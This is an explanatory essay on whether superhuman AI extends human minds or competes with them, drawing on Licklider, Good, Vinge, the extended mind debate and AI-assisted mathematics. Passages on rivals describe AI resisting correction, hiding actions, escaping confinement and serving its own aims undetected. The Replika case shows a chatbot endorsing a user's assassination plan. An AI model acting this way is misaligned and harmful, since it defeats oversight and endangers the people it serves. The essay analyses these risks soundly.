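# Superhuman AI: extension of human minds or competitor to them?

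## What does it mean to call AI an extension of minds or a competitor to them?

Superhuman AI is artificial intelligence that outperforms the best humans at intellectual tasks. Some systems are superhuman in a single field, such as chess, and useless outside it. The term can also mean a system that outperforms people intellectually in nearly every field, and most hopes and fears about superhuman AI concern this broader kind.

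Since the early years of electronic computing, writers have offered two views of what computers would mean for human thought. In one, AI is an extension that enlarges what people can understand and do, much as writing did. In the other, it is a competitor that takes over people's work, contests their control or outlasts them. Each term covers several separate claims, and a single system can extend a person in one respect while competing with that person, or with somebody else, in another.

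### The basic terms

Intelligence amplification means using technology to increase what a person can think or solve, with the person still directing the work. IEEE's reference page *Intelligence Amplification* contrasts it with research that tries to reproduce human reasoning in independent systems. The page traces the idea to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who wrote about amplifying intelligence in 1956. Ashby reasoned from the law of requisite variety, which says that a controller needs at least as wide a range of responses as the system it regulates. Unaided people lack that range in a complicated environment, and a machine that searches many possibilities quickly can make up the difference.

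Two further words describe how well people and machines do together. Augmentation means that a person does better with an AI than without it. Synergy, which some papers call complementarity, means that the pair does better than either alone. Suppose a doctor reading scans catches 80 tumours in 100, an AI catches 90, and the two together catch 86. The AI has augmented the doctor, but there is no synergy, because the AI alone would catch more tumours. Having the AI do the task without a person's contribution is automation. Showing that an AI improves a doctor's results therefore doesn't prove that the doctor is still needed for the task.

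An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps to reach a goal. Engineers usually build one by wrapping a language model in a "harness" (Liu, 2026, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*). The harness is software that runs the searches and programs the model calls for, feeds back the results and controls what the model sees next. Much of the case for seeing AI as a competitor depends on agents, because they choose their next step and a tool like a calculator does not.

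### Three questions about extension

The claim that an AI extends someone's mind becomes checkable once one asks who sets the goals, who judges the results, and whether the person could stop the system or do without it. (Philosophers have a stronger thesis, the extended mind, on which things outside the skull can be literal parts of a person's mind. A system could pass all of these checks and still fail that one.)

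The psychologist and computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider described the simplest case of extension in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). In the man-machine systems of the past, he wrote, the human operator supplied "the initiative, the direction, the integration, and the criterion". The machine extended the operator's arm or eye. Initiative and direction involve setting goals, and the criterion is the standard the operator judges by.

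People can give up setting their own goals even when no AI is trying to take over that role. *Doom Researching* (2026), a paper on compulsive AI-assisted information seeking, describes three levels of reliance. At the lowest level, a researcher has the AI fetch a reference or convert a unit. At the next, the AI summarises literature that the researcher no longer reads. At the highest, the researcher asks the AI what to think and which questions matter. The software could be identical in all three cases, so inspecting it alone would not show whether it was extending anyone's mind.

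Judging an answer means deciding whether it is correct and whether it was worth having. A machine can take over the first part and leave the second to the person. A fairly direct way to check how much judging a user still does is to insert some wrong answers and count how many the user catches, since a user who catches none may still feel in charge.

Whether people can stop a system is a question of power, and whether they can do without it is a question of dependence. Dependence alone does little to settle whether the system is an extension or a competitor. Licklider took the word "symbiosis" from the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, where the tree cannot reproduce without the insect and the insect cannot eat without the tree, and he meant the comparison as a recommendation. The engineer Douglas Engelbart observed in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) that anyone who functions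 well in a modern culture is already "augmented" by language, tools, methods and training. Nobody calls language a competitor, though nobody could do without it. Dependence matters because a person who cannot do without a system has little control over what it is for, and has even less if the system can act for itself.

### Three senses of "competitor"

The mildest kind of competitor is a substitute, a machine that does work people used to do. It needs no aims of its own and can displace workers just as thoroughly while following instructions. One can find out whether an AI is a substitute by looking at tasks, jobs and wages.

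A rival is an agent that acts on aims that conflict with people's. A machine that does damage through a fault, or by doing exactly what a malicious owner wants, is dangerous but not a rival. The relevant evidence is whether the agent resists correction, hides what it is doing, or takes money, computing power or access that its task does not require. This is the strongest sense of the word, because a rival works against the people who try to put things right. It is also among the oldest. The timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes Alan Turing predicting in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

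In the third sense, AI is a successor that replaces humans as the main bearer of civilisation. This could happen through rivalry, but people might also die out for an unrelated reason or hand over willingly. Whether succession would be a loss depends partly on values, so measurement alone can't settle it.

None of these senses implies the others. A society could replace people with obedient AI in its economy, culture and government until people had little influence left, even though no AI was their rival. Recent writers call this gradual disempowerment. Conversely, an agent that was superhuman only at breaking into computers would be a poor substitute for most workers but might be a formidable rival.

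### A mathematician with three machines

Suppose a mathematician first works with a pocket calculator. *Revising Bloom's Taxonomy for Dual-Mode Cognition in Human-AI Systems* (2026) describes this arrangement as one in which the human decides what to calculate and interprets the results. The mathematician could also do the sums by hand if necessary. The calculator easily meets all the criteria for an extension.

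"Computer" was once a job title. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025) classifies several machines by their effect on human cognition: the abacus gives its user a new skill, the calculator leaves cognition unaffected, and the digital computer, compared with the human computer, brings deskilling. A machine can therefore extend the mind of one person while replacing the work of another. People can argue indefinitely about whether computing machinery "extends the mind" if one side is thinking of the person who requests the calculation and the other of the person who used to do it.

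A mathematician might use a proof assistant, a program such as Lean. Liu describes how people write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language and a small trusted "kernel" checks them mechanically. Peter Scholze challenged others to formalise a difficult theorem of his and Dustin Clausen's, and a team led by Johan Commelin did so. Mathematicians chose the theorem and already had a proof. They relied on the machine to check whether each step follows, which is the reason for using a proof assistant.

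People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the original question meant, because even a perfect checker can only certify the statement it is given. This step is easy to overlook. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released results on 372 problems from an internal model, and 42% of them came with a complete Lean certificate. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), nobody had confirmed at the time that the formalised statements matched the originals. Liu reports a similar dispute over an earlier OpenAI result on the equations of fluid flow.

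Mathematicians also depend on a proof assistant in a different way from a calculator, which only saves them time. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found while working with Anthropic's AI Claude. Liu records that the proof arrived as about 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean, with a short explanatory note. No one is going to read a proof that long, so a mathematician who gave up the proof assistant would lose the grounds for accepting the theorem in that form.

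The last machine chooses its own problems. In a footnote in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the statistician I. J. Good mentioned Mieczysław Choynowski's 1957 suggestion that a "problem-putting machine" might be more economical than a problem-solving one. Most of the celebrated results of 2026 came from machines working on problems that people had given them. OpenAI said it had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). A machine can evidently do all of the mathematics on a question that it had no part in asking. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia produced the whole mathematical content of a paper, from understanding the problem to the final calculations, with no human intervention. But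 when Aletheia solved four open problems in a study of 700, the mathematician Paul Erdős had left behind all 700.

Choosing good problems is a separate ability. *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (2026) reviews systems that generate conjectures, counterexamples and constructions, and finds that they are designed to produce these objects, not to select "high taste" problems. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) distinguishes two possible outcomes if a machine had that ability too. The AI might make discoveries that people find interesting or important, or it might pursue what it finds interesting itself. The second outcome would start a separate strand of "AI mathematics" that people might find dull or already know.

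Either way, the mathematician no longer sets the goals, and in the second outcome no longer judges the worth of the results. The machine then takes over part of the job that calculators and proof assistants did not. Liu expects that work machines can easily do will eventually lose its value, at least to hiring committees, and remarks that the advancement of mathematics and the survival of mathematicians may diverge. The question is difficult because a machine could extend mathematics while displacing the people who do it.

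An AI that pursued its own questions would still not be a rival, or at least not yet. *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* (2026) pictures the AI as a miner who decides where to dig next, and points out that the computing resources it uses must ultimately serve all mathematicians. An AI with its own questions would draw on those shared resources. This would be an ordinary conflict over resources, which people could end by changing the allocation. The AI would become a rival if it acted to stop them from reducing its share.

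Even then, AI might remain an extension of human minds when it comes to understanding. Liu divides research into six stages: discovery, problem solving, verification, understanding, communication and application. A person who reads a machine's proof and sees why it works has understood something that was out of reach before, whoever asked the question. Liu argues that people who understand a machine's solution and explain it to others contribute more to human understanding than those who used the tools to obtain it.

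Whether an AI model is an extension of human minds or a competitor to them depends as much on how people set it up as on what it can do, so the question makes little sense until we know the setup. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) presents a workbench on which a mathematician directs several AI agents as the research develops. Its design allows autonomous reasoners like Aletheia to run within the workbench, so the same reasoner could work under a mathematician's direction or without it.

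### Licklider's interim

Licklider's 1960 essay is an early and unusually careful statement of the view that AI extends human minds. It distinguishes symbiosis from two other arrangements. The first is "mechanically extended man", a phrase he took from a writer named North, in which only the human thinks and the rest is equipment. The second is automation. Licklider noticed that the operators who remained in large computer-centred systems mostly handled functions that nobody had managed to automate, and were "there more to help than to be helped". North might have called these systems "humanly extended machines", but Licklider considered them failed attempts at full automation.

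Licklider's case for partnership rested on a small experiment on himself. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tracked what he did during the hours he regarded as work, and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. To compare six experiments on how well people make out speech against noise, he spent several hours converting the results to a common measure, then only a few seconds comparing them. He also admitted that his choice of what to attempt had depended, to an embarrassing extent, on whether the clerical work was feasible. As he conceded, a study whose only subject is the experimenter is weak evidence. Still, his reliance on clerical feasibility suggests that a machine that doesn't choose people's goals can change them a good deal by making new ones practical.

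In the partnership he foresaw, people would set goals, form hypotheses, ask questions and evaluate. Computers would turn hypotheses into testable models, run the calculations and plot the graphs. They would also do some diagnosis and pattern-matching, in a "clearly secondary" role. The essay's summary gives this division without reservation, but in the body he writes that goals and motivation will come from the human side "at least in the early years".

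Licklider thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of the functions then considered exclusive to it. A geometry program was already proving theorems at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students, with similar errors. To avoid arguing with people who believed in thinking machines, he proposed "conceding dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". He was partly being diplomatic, but the rest of the passage suggests that he also meant it. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it. "The 15 may be 10 or 500", he added, but he expected that those years should be the most creative and exciting in intellectual history.

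*What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a recent case in which AI took on a much larger share of the discovery, and mathematicians then checked, digested and presented the result. This can be read as Licklider's humanly extended machine, with people doing the parts that nobody has automated yet, or as a partnership in which people keep the part that matters most to them. The choice depends on whether checking and digesting are leftover tasks or the purpose of the work, which the division of labour alone does not settle.

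### Engelbart's loop and Good's

Two years after Licklider, Engelbart wrote a research programme for the US Air Force at the Stanford Research Institute. He defined augmenting human intellect as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions. His leading example was an architect working at a screen with a computer "clerk". The architect sketches a building on a hillside, and the clerk calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect then decides what to do about it.

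Engelbart credited the term "intelligence amplifier" to Ashby. He rejected it at first because he did not plan to make people themselves cleverer, but later accepted it on the understanding that the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system of a trained human with language, artefacts and methods. The processes of that system remain "subject to human motivation, purpose, and will". Engelbart planned to pursue the quickest gains first and use the improved effectiveness to pursue the next ones, so he wanted to begin with computer programming, the skill on which later tools would depend.

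People are part of this loop of self-improvement, but Good described one that runs without them. In the 1962 essay he supposed that engineers might build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then for more money that of a baby, and for a little more that of a baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He thought science would then develop explosively and human scientists "might have to take a back seat". He also expected unemployment, and thought the machines should give political and economic advice to make up for the trouble they caused. He wanted there to be only one such advisory machine, controlled by the United Nations. His guess for the date was 1978.

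The famous version is Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Its central passage, which Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quotes at length, is short enough to take step by step:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is by definition one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
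3. Such a machine could therefore design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind.
4. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The definition is stronger than necessary for the argument, since a machine that surpassed people only at designing machines would be enough to start the process. The third step, however, relies on an assumption about speed that Good doesn't state there. Even if a machine can design a better one, the series could slow down or level off if each improvement is much harder to find than the one before. Whether AI research behaves like that is an empirical question.

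Good wanted these machines built, and his abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. But whether such a machine would be an extension or a rival depends entirely on his proviso that it be docile, and in the quoted passage he gives no reason to expect that it will be.

### Vinge's doubts about the easier road

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, addressed that proviso in a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. He thought Good had missed the most disturbing consequence of his own argument, which was that an ultraintelligent machine would be nobody's tool, just as people are not "the tools of rabbits, robins, or chimpanzees".

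The comparison is vivid but not quite fair, since rabbits did not design humans or have a say in what humans would want. Vinge argued against the obvious ways of using that advantage, which are to confine the machine or build rules into it. He compared confinement to being locked in your house by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. A year for you would be about half a minute for them, and he thought that over a period of years you would surely find a way out. Any rules strict enough to work, he argued, would leave the machine clearly less able than one without them, so human competition would favour the dangerous version. This argument depends on the loss of ability being large, which he asserted but did not show.

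He also listed three routes to superhuman intelligence besides a computer that "wakes up": large networks together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He called work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification, and thought it was very likely a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI alone, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans and engineers can build on that. In his view, a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test of the time. He proposed entering teams of humans and computers in chess tournaments, building decision-support systems that users could guide as well as consult, and developing direct links between nerves and electronics.

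After making the case for amplification, Vinge wrote that he had hoped to find "clearly safer approaches" but was sure only that the proposals might give people more options. He noted that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". He also argued that millions of years of evolution have led people to see competition as deadly, and that amplified people would keep that tendency. He thought a creature built from scratch might possibly be more benign than one "based on fang and talon".

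The first of these doubts applies even if the technology works as intended. The amplified person sets the goals, judges the results and can switch the equipment off, so for that person the technology is an extension on every count. For everyone else, the amplified person may be a substitute and, if their aims conflict, something very like a rival, though a human one. The second doubt still holds for people, but it is weaker as a comparison with AI than it was in 1993, because today's language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and so do not start from scratch in the sense he meant.

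Two of the founders of the extension picture had reservations about it that their successors do not always repeat. Licklider thought the partnership would probably end. Vinge urged researchers to take amplification seriously but did not think it safe by default. Even in his most hopeful outcome, in which humans become their own successors, those who chose to stay unaltered would get benign treatment, perhaps with "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". They would seem to pass the test about who sets the goals, but would not actually be setting them.

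In *The Technological Singularity*, notes for a talk to AI researchers, Vinge (2010) returned to the subject with a slightly softer view. He observed that many enthusiasts regard amplification as a safe and comforting path because they think people who are themselves becoming smarter will find the change easy to navigate. He did not expect extreme amplification to be especially safe if it came abruptly, since humans are "naturally bloody-minded", but he allowed that it could also proceed gradually. He paraphrased the writer David Brin's idea of how the parts would divide the work: the computer would supply processing power that can grow as needed, and the organic brain would keep doing what it has always been good at, wanting things and setting aims. Vinge doubted the staying power of the organic part, writing that biological life has its virtues but "doesn't have legs" in this context.

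## Can a system that outthinks its user be part of the user's mind?

Vinge reported Brin's picture of a brain that wants things and acquires much more processing power. That leaves open whether the added machinery would be part of the person's mind or only serve it. Philosophers have argued over this question since the 1990s, mostly using the examples of notebooks, calculators and telephones. Some people who call AI an extension of the mind mean it literally. The conditions philosophers worked out for a notebook can be used to test that claim on a machine that reasons better than its owner.

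### Otto's notebook

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), the best-known statement of the extended mind thesis, begins with the video game Tetris, in which players judge whether a falling shape will fit a slot. Rotating the shape mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while rotating it on the screen by pressing a button takes about 300, including the time needed to select the button. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who studied Tetris players, found that people often press the button to find out whether the shape fits, not only to put it in place.

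A future player might have a neural implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. The implant's work seems to be part of the player's thinking. But the button does the same job by the same sort of computation, and the only obvious difference is that it lies outside the skull. Anyone who excludes the button for that reason is assuming what is in dispute. Clark and Chalmers generalise this into what Clark later called the parity principle. When some part of the world does a job that we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head, it is part of the thinking.

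The second example, probably the most famous in this literature, extends the argument from processes to beliefs. A sceptic could accept that people calculate partly on paper and still insist that their beliefs are in their brains. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. When he hears of the exhibition, he looks up the address in his notebook and goes too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, since most of anyone's beliefs are unused most of the time. Clark and Chalmers think Otto also believed it before he looked it up, and that his belief was in the notebook.

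Nobody describes Inga as believing that her memory contains the address and then consulting it. Otto uses his notebook so automatically that it complicates the explanation, without improving it, to say he believed only that the notebook contained the address and formed a belief about the street when he read it. If he had written down 51st Street by mistake, he would have walked to 51st Street, even if nothing inside his body had been different before he read the entry.

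Four features make the notebook a good candidate:

1. Availability: Otto always has it with him and rarely acts without it when it is relevant.
2. Access: he can get the information without difficulty.
3. Trust: he automatically accepts what he reads there.
4. Past endorsement: he consciously accepted each entry at some earlier time, which is why it is there.

Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether a person must have endorsed information in the past for it to count as a belief, because people may pick up ordinary beliefs without noticing. They also expected no sharp line between hard cases, and thought the Internet would probably fail several of their criteria for most users. They did not claim that conscious experience extends into notebooks, and allowed that it may depend on the brain alone.

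### Coupled to a mind or part of one

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa use the term "coupling-constitution fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that an object is part of a thinker because the two interact closely. They parody it with a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. The neurons that make a muscle contract are also coupled to the muscle, but they are not part of it. For Adams and Aizawa, whether an object is part of the thinker depends on what goes on inside the object. They propose that thinking consists of certain kinds of causal process that involve "non-derived content". A thought about a tree is about a tree without anyone having agreed that it should be, whereas the ink in Otto's notebook has meaning only by convention. They concede that psychology has no well-established account of what makes a process cognitive.

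Clark, in *Memento's Revenge*, answers that people think with mental images of overlapping circles, and that convention gives those overlaps their meaning. Adams and Aizawa have a good response, which is that convention explains what circles on paper mean, but the image in the head might get its meaning in some other way, just as thoughts about cars do even though somebody had to invent cars first. Clark's stronger argument is that he never said the notebook could think by itself, which a single neuron can't do either. He argues that the notebook counts because of its role in Otto's whole system of beliefs, desires and actions, and that mere contact with Otto would not be enough. His direct reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, attributes much of the dispute to "mutual failures of communication". A real disagreement remains about whether a thing's role or its inner workings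 make it part of a mind.

Adams and Aizawa support their position by comparing the brain with DVD players, mobile phones and digital cameras. They argue that the brain can handle language and recognise faces in varied conditions, while these devices cannot, because it processes information differently. Machines can now do both, so this gap in ability is no longer evidence for their position. The position could still be right, since a language model may work quite unlike a brain, and it remains an open question whether its internal states mean anything apart from human conventions. But even if an AI did have whatever makes a process cognitive, it would not follow that the AI was part of its user's mind. A superhuman AI might well have enough going on inside it to be a separate mind.

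Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, grants that people rely on their surroundings heavily and in unexpected ways, a view called embedded cognition. But he thinks this view explains the same facts as the extended mind while keeping the mind inside the person, where common sense puts it. We have to know about the German economy of the 1920s to understand Germany's invasion of Poland, even though that economy was not part of the invasion. When two theories explain the facts equally well, he prefers the one that requires less revision of what we already think.

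Rupert also argues that notebooks and biological memory behave too differently to belong to one scientific category. Someone who tried to follow a conversation by writing it all down and leafing back through the notes would be impossible to talk to. An AI that listened and prompted its user instantly would weaken that example, though not the general point. Clark suspects that the mechanisms inside the head differ as much from one another as from anything outside it.

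The choice between these theories makes little practical difference for Otto, since losing the notebook would harm him on either view. It matters more when the external object can reason, because a person may then have to decide whether to treat its conclusions as their own thoughts or as somebody else's.

### The four conditions and a superhuman AI

An AI that a person carries everywhere and consults before most decisions meets the availability condition about as well as Otto's notebook. Occasional gaps in access don't matter, since Otto keeps his beliefs when he showers without his notebook, and Inga keeps hers when she sleeps. Asking questions in plain language makes access easy, and a brain implant would make it easier still without affecting the other two conditions.

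The trust condition is harder to meet. Clark explains that the user should not normally subject the information to critical scrutiny, "unlike the opinions of other people", and should find it about as trustworthy as a clear memory. He thought mobile access to Google failed this condition. Many people might trust a superhuman AI that much, and they might be right to if its record were good enough. But the condition concerns how the user treats the source, not whether the source deserves trust, so it lets an AI into the mind of a careless user but excludes it from the mind of a careful one who double-checks its answers.

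Inga trusts her memory even though she can't inspect how it works, so being unable to follow an AI's reasoning is not enough reason to distrust it. A better reason for caution is that the AI's errors might go unnoticed. People usually find out when a memory or notebook is wrong. If Otto's notebook puts the museum on 51st Street, he will go there and find no museum. But people would want a superhuman AI most for questions they could not answer themselves, and they might never discover that an answer was wrong, except in fields such as mathematics, where a proof checker can test it.

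The philosopher Kim Sterelny raised a related worry about tampering. The parts of a brain evolved together, under pressure to send one another reliable signals, but a notebook lies in a shared space where other people can alter it, so its owner has reason to be on guard. Clark accepts that tampering is possible but points out that people are often not on guard. Viewers of a film clip, for example, can miss large changes to a scene because they rely on it to stay the same. Clark suggests that the less people defend themselves against a source, the more it works like an internal one. If someone began altering Otto's notebook, and Otto noticed and became cautious, the notebook would stop being part of his mind.

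The provider of a commercial AI retrains the model, changes its instructions or replaces it, often with good intentions. A user who notices may become wary of the AI, and by Clark's test it then stops being part of that user's mind. If the extended mind thesis is true, a user who doesn't notice has let a company alter part of their mind. Clark and Chalmers had already suggested that interfering with a person's surroundings might sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. The thesis would give users stronger grounds to complain about such changes, but no control over them. *The ethics of extension*, a blog post from Autonomy, takes the thesis as a reason to ask who should own and control the technology that people think with.

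Past endorsement causes the most trouble, because an AI is most useful when it provides answers that the user has never considered. Rupert found the same problem with telephone directory assistance. The operator was always available and easy to reach, and callers believed whatever number they heard. If availability, access and trust were enough, everyone with a telephone would have had true beliefs about the numbers of thousands of strangers. That is absurd, so the thesis seems to need past endorsement as well. But conscious endorsement happens inside the head, so requiring it gives the brain back the special status that the thesis was supposed to remove. It then seems simpler to say that Otto uses a notebook than to say that the notebook is part of his mind.

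The result is even odder if a superhuman AI replaces the operator. A child with access to the AI would already believe the answer to every question it could settle, including questions nobody had thought of. Keeping the endorsement condition avoids this but excludes nearly everything that makes the AI superhuman. The user's beliefs could still include the AI's record of what the user had read and accepted, but a notebook could hold that record just as well.

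Only beliefs have to be endorsed, though, not processes. The Tetris button can be part of a player's thinking without the player endorsing it. By the parity principle, an AI could likewise be part of someone's reasoning even if its unread conclusions were not among that person's beliefs. The extended mind thesis is more plausible for AI in this weaker form.

Even then, the user might not understand the result. Terry Dartnall gave Clark the example of a person with a chip in their head that holds a treatise on nuclear physics, perhaps in a language they cannot read. Surely that person does not know nuclear physics. Clark replied that people can learn a Latin text by heart without understanding it, and that this still seems to be knowledge of some kind. Perhaps it is, but few people would want all their knowledge to be like that. Similarly, somebody who has a machine-written proof millions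 of lines long can rely on the theorem without having any idea why it is true.

### A second thinker

Clark and Chalmers saw no reason in principle why a person's mental states could not lie partly in another thinker, as well as in an object like a notebook. In an unusually interdependent couple, one partner's beliefs might do for the other what the notebook does for Otto. A waiter might hold a regular customer's beliefs about their favourite meals, and a secretary, an accountant or a collaborator might qualify too. Clark and Chalmers thought this depended on a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility. Clark later added that other people would count only in rare cases.

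They are rare because people usually treat one another as advisers. Someone who asks for advice weighs it and can still reject it. To make the adviser part of their own mind, they would have to accept the advice without weighing it. This is a strange thing to recommend when the adviser is a superhuman AI, since weighing its answers is the user's main protection. Current AI systems are better described as advisers to anyone who still checks their answers.

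Keith Butler objected to the extended mind because the brain always has the final say. Clark replied by applying the same test inside the head. If only the frontal lobes had the final say, the test would limit the mind to the frontal lobes, and there may be no single place in the brain where decisions happen. Stored memories make no decisions, yet they are part of the mind. This reply is persuasive for notebooks, which also only store things. But an AI can also select the options and supply the reasons, and because Clark's argument doesn't require a controlling centre, it doesn't guarantee that the person will be at the centre of the combined system.

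Clark assumes elsewhere that the person will be at the centre. "Cognition is organism centered even when it is not organism bound", he writes, a claim that *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes and challenges. That review proposes "human-extended machine cognition", in which people extend the machine. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* presents the idea as a possible guide to building intelligent systems that combine the complementary strengths of people and machines. North's "humanly extended machine" was much the same idea, but Licklider regarded it as automation that had fallen short. The parity principle doesn't favour either direction. If an AI can think at all, and a person contributes to its work only by approving a step now and then, the principle makes the person part of the AI's thinking as readily as it makes the AI part of the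 person's.

Everyday use of AI often falls between taking advice and thinking for oneself. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) coined the word "midtended" for hybrid processes between creation that a person directs from within and extended processes that draw on outside resources. For example, someone who begins a sentence and accepts an AI's suggested ending has neither quite intended those words nor exactly taken advice.

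A person and an AI can also produce a bad thought together. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) examines the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who in December 2021 spent weeks discussing a plan to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II with "Sarai", a companion chatbot on the app Replika. Chail believed he was a trained assassin of the Sith, the villains of the Star Wars films. The chatbot's replies affirmed this belief, called him "well trained" and described the plan as viable. Chail then went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow.

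Osler argues that the delusion was distributed across Chail and the software. A notebook would have preserved the plan, but the chatbot also elaborated it and provided what felt like another person's agreement. When a long-married couple remember an event together, each can correct the other, so their agreement is some evidence that the memory is accurate. A chatbot that agrees with almost everything makes its user feel confirmed without checking what the user believes. Chail had a clinical diagnosis of delusional thinking and hallucinations, and one case cannot show what he would have done without the chatbot. Osler is also proposing a way to describe such cases, not measuring how common they are. Still, the example shows that extending a mind need not improve it.

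Osler also treats integration as a matter of degree. It depends on factors such as how much the user trusts the tool, how durable the connection is, how far the tool has adapted to the user and how easily the user can interpret what it provides. A superhuman AI could score very high on trust and adaptation but very low on interpretability. Describing it this way may be more useful than deciding whether it is inside or outside the mind.

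### Handing over a problem or gaining a concept

Carter and Nielsen (2017), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, distinguish two ways of using a computer. People can give it a problem and take back the answer, which leaves their way of thinking unchanged, or they can gain new concepts from it and think with those. This distinction avoids most of the difficulty of deciding where a user's mind ends. The essay recommends interfaces that let people work with the representations inside machine-learning models, meaning the patterns a model has formed from its data.

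Suppose a model trained on molecules has learned a regularity that chemists have no name for. A chemist could simply ask it for the best molecule for some purpose. But if the program had a control that varied the regularity and showed the effects, the chemist might gradually learn to see molecules in terms of it, and could keep doing so without the computer.

The term "AI extender" refers to an AI that extends its user's cognitive abilities, and it covers both kinds of help. Extenders form a continuum, from external systems only loosely connected to the user to processes the user has absorbed so completely that the brain performs them and the tool is no longer needed. A newly learned concept belongs at the absorbed end. Even Adams and Aizawa could agree that it is part of the chemist's mind, because it is now in the chemist's head.

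Learning from a superhuman system works only for ideas that people can grasp. Chess players have picked up some concepts from the program AlphaZero, but part of such a system's advantage may come from handling more considerations at once than any person can, and people can't learn to do that through any interface. Handing the problem to the system is also usually quicker than learning from it, even if the user loses some skill in the long run.

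In *Enhancement and assessment in the AI age*, Hernández-Orallo warns against training people for tasks AI cannot yet do, since there may be none left sooner than expected. He asks readers to imagine a world in which AI has every human skill. In that world, nobody would need to learn the chemist's concept to get a good molecule, but people who learned it could still think something they could not think before.

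### Whose interests the larger mind serves

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, use the idea of the extended mind as a guide to AI safety. They argue that safety researchers should stop treating AI as an outside agent to constrain, because it already shapes people's attention and judgement from within. Under the "co-regulation" they propose, people keep responsibility for goals and values, AI contributes pattern recognition and large-scale inference, and each limits the other. They warn against unstructured delegation, in which people hand over the evaluation of ideas without developing new habits that preserve their own judgement. They suggest requiring systems to justify their answers, signal uncertainty and draw on varied sources.

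These requests are sensible, but they would apply to any adviser, so they don't depend on the AI being part of the self. It is also unclear how users could do their share of the regulating. Gutoreva and colleagues hold that AI acts partly before conscious deliberation, at a level conventional oversight cannot reach, and users would presumably struggle to reach it too.

One of their proposed measures has a similar weakness. They would measure the coupling between a person and an AI by the mutual information between the person's decisions and the AI's, which is how much one set of decisions reveals about the other. Mutual information is symmetric, so it is the same whether the AI follows the person or the person follows the AI. Their other proposal, to measure how far people's conclusions diverge from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions, would come closer to detecting deference.

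If Clark and Chalmers are right that there is "nothing sacred about skull and skin", an AI's being outside the head is no reason to deny that it is part of someone's mind. But their conditions don't cover whose aims the added part serves. An accountant, one of their examples, could be always available and trusted without question while stealing from the client. The conditions concern the client's habits and attitudes, so the accountant would still count as part of the client's mind, at least until the client became suspicious. A superhuman AI that served its own aims, or its provider's, could also meet the conditions, and it would probably be better than the accountant at avoiding suspicion. It would count as part of the user's mind even though the user did not set its goals, could not judge its results and did not know there was anything to stop.

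## Would a direct link to the brain let people keep up with AI?

Advocates of merger think a better connection to a superhuman AI might help people follow what it is doing. Merger means joining a human brain and an AI so closely that they work as one mind. The connection would be a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain or writes signals to it without using muscles or senses. Paralysed people already use such devices to move cursors and to speak. Advocates expect later versions to do much more, and to be for everybody.

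### The case for merging

Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, thinks people communicate too slowly to keep up with AI. *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (每经网, 2026) reports that he repeated the argument to China's state broadcaster in September 2026. He said people manage about 100 bits per second at their peak, while computers exchange trillions. (A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options.) Even for a friendly AI willing to serve people, he said, talking to them would be like a person talking to a tree. He argued that any technology that speeds up human communication should therefore improve alignment, the match between what AI systems do and what people want.

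According to 凤凰网's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026), the long-term plan is for implants to let people use information fast enough to compete with AI, and so remove the danger AI poses to society. Musk conceded that today's devices are very far from the link he has in mind.

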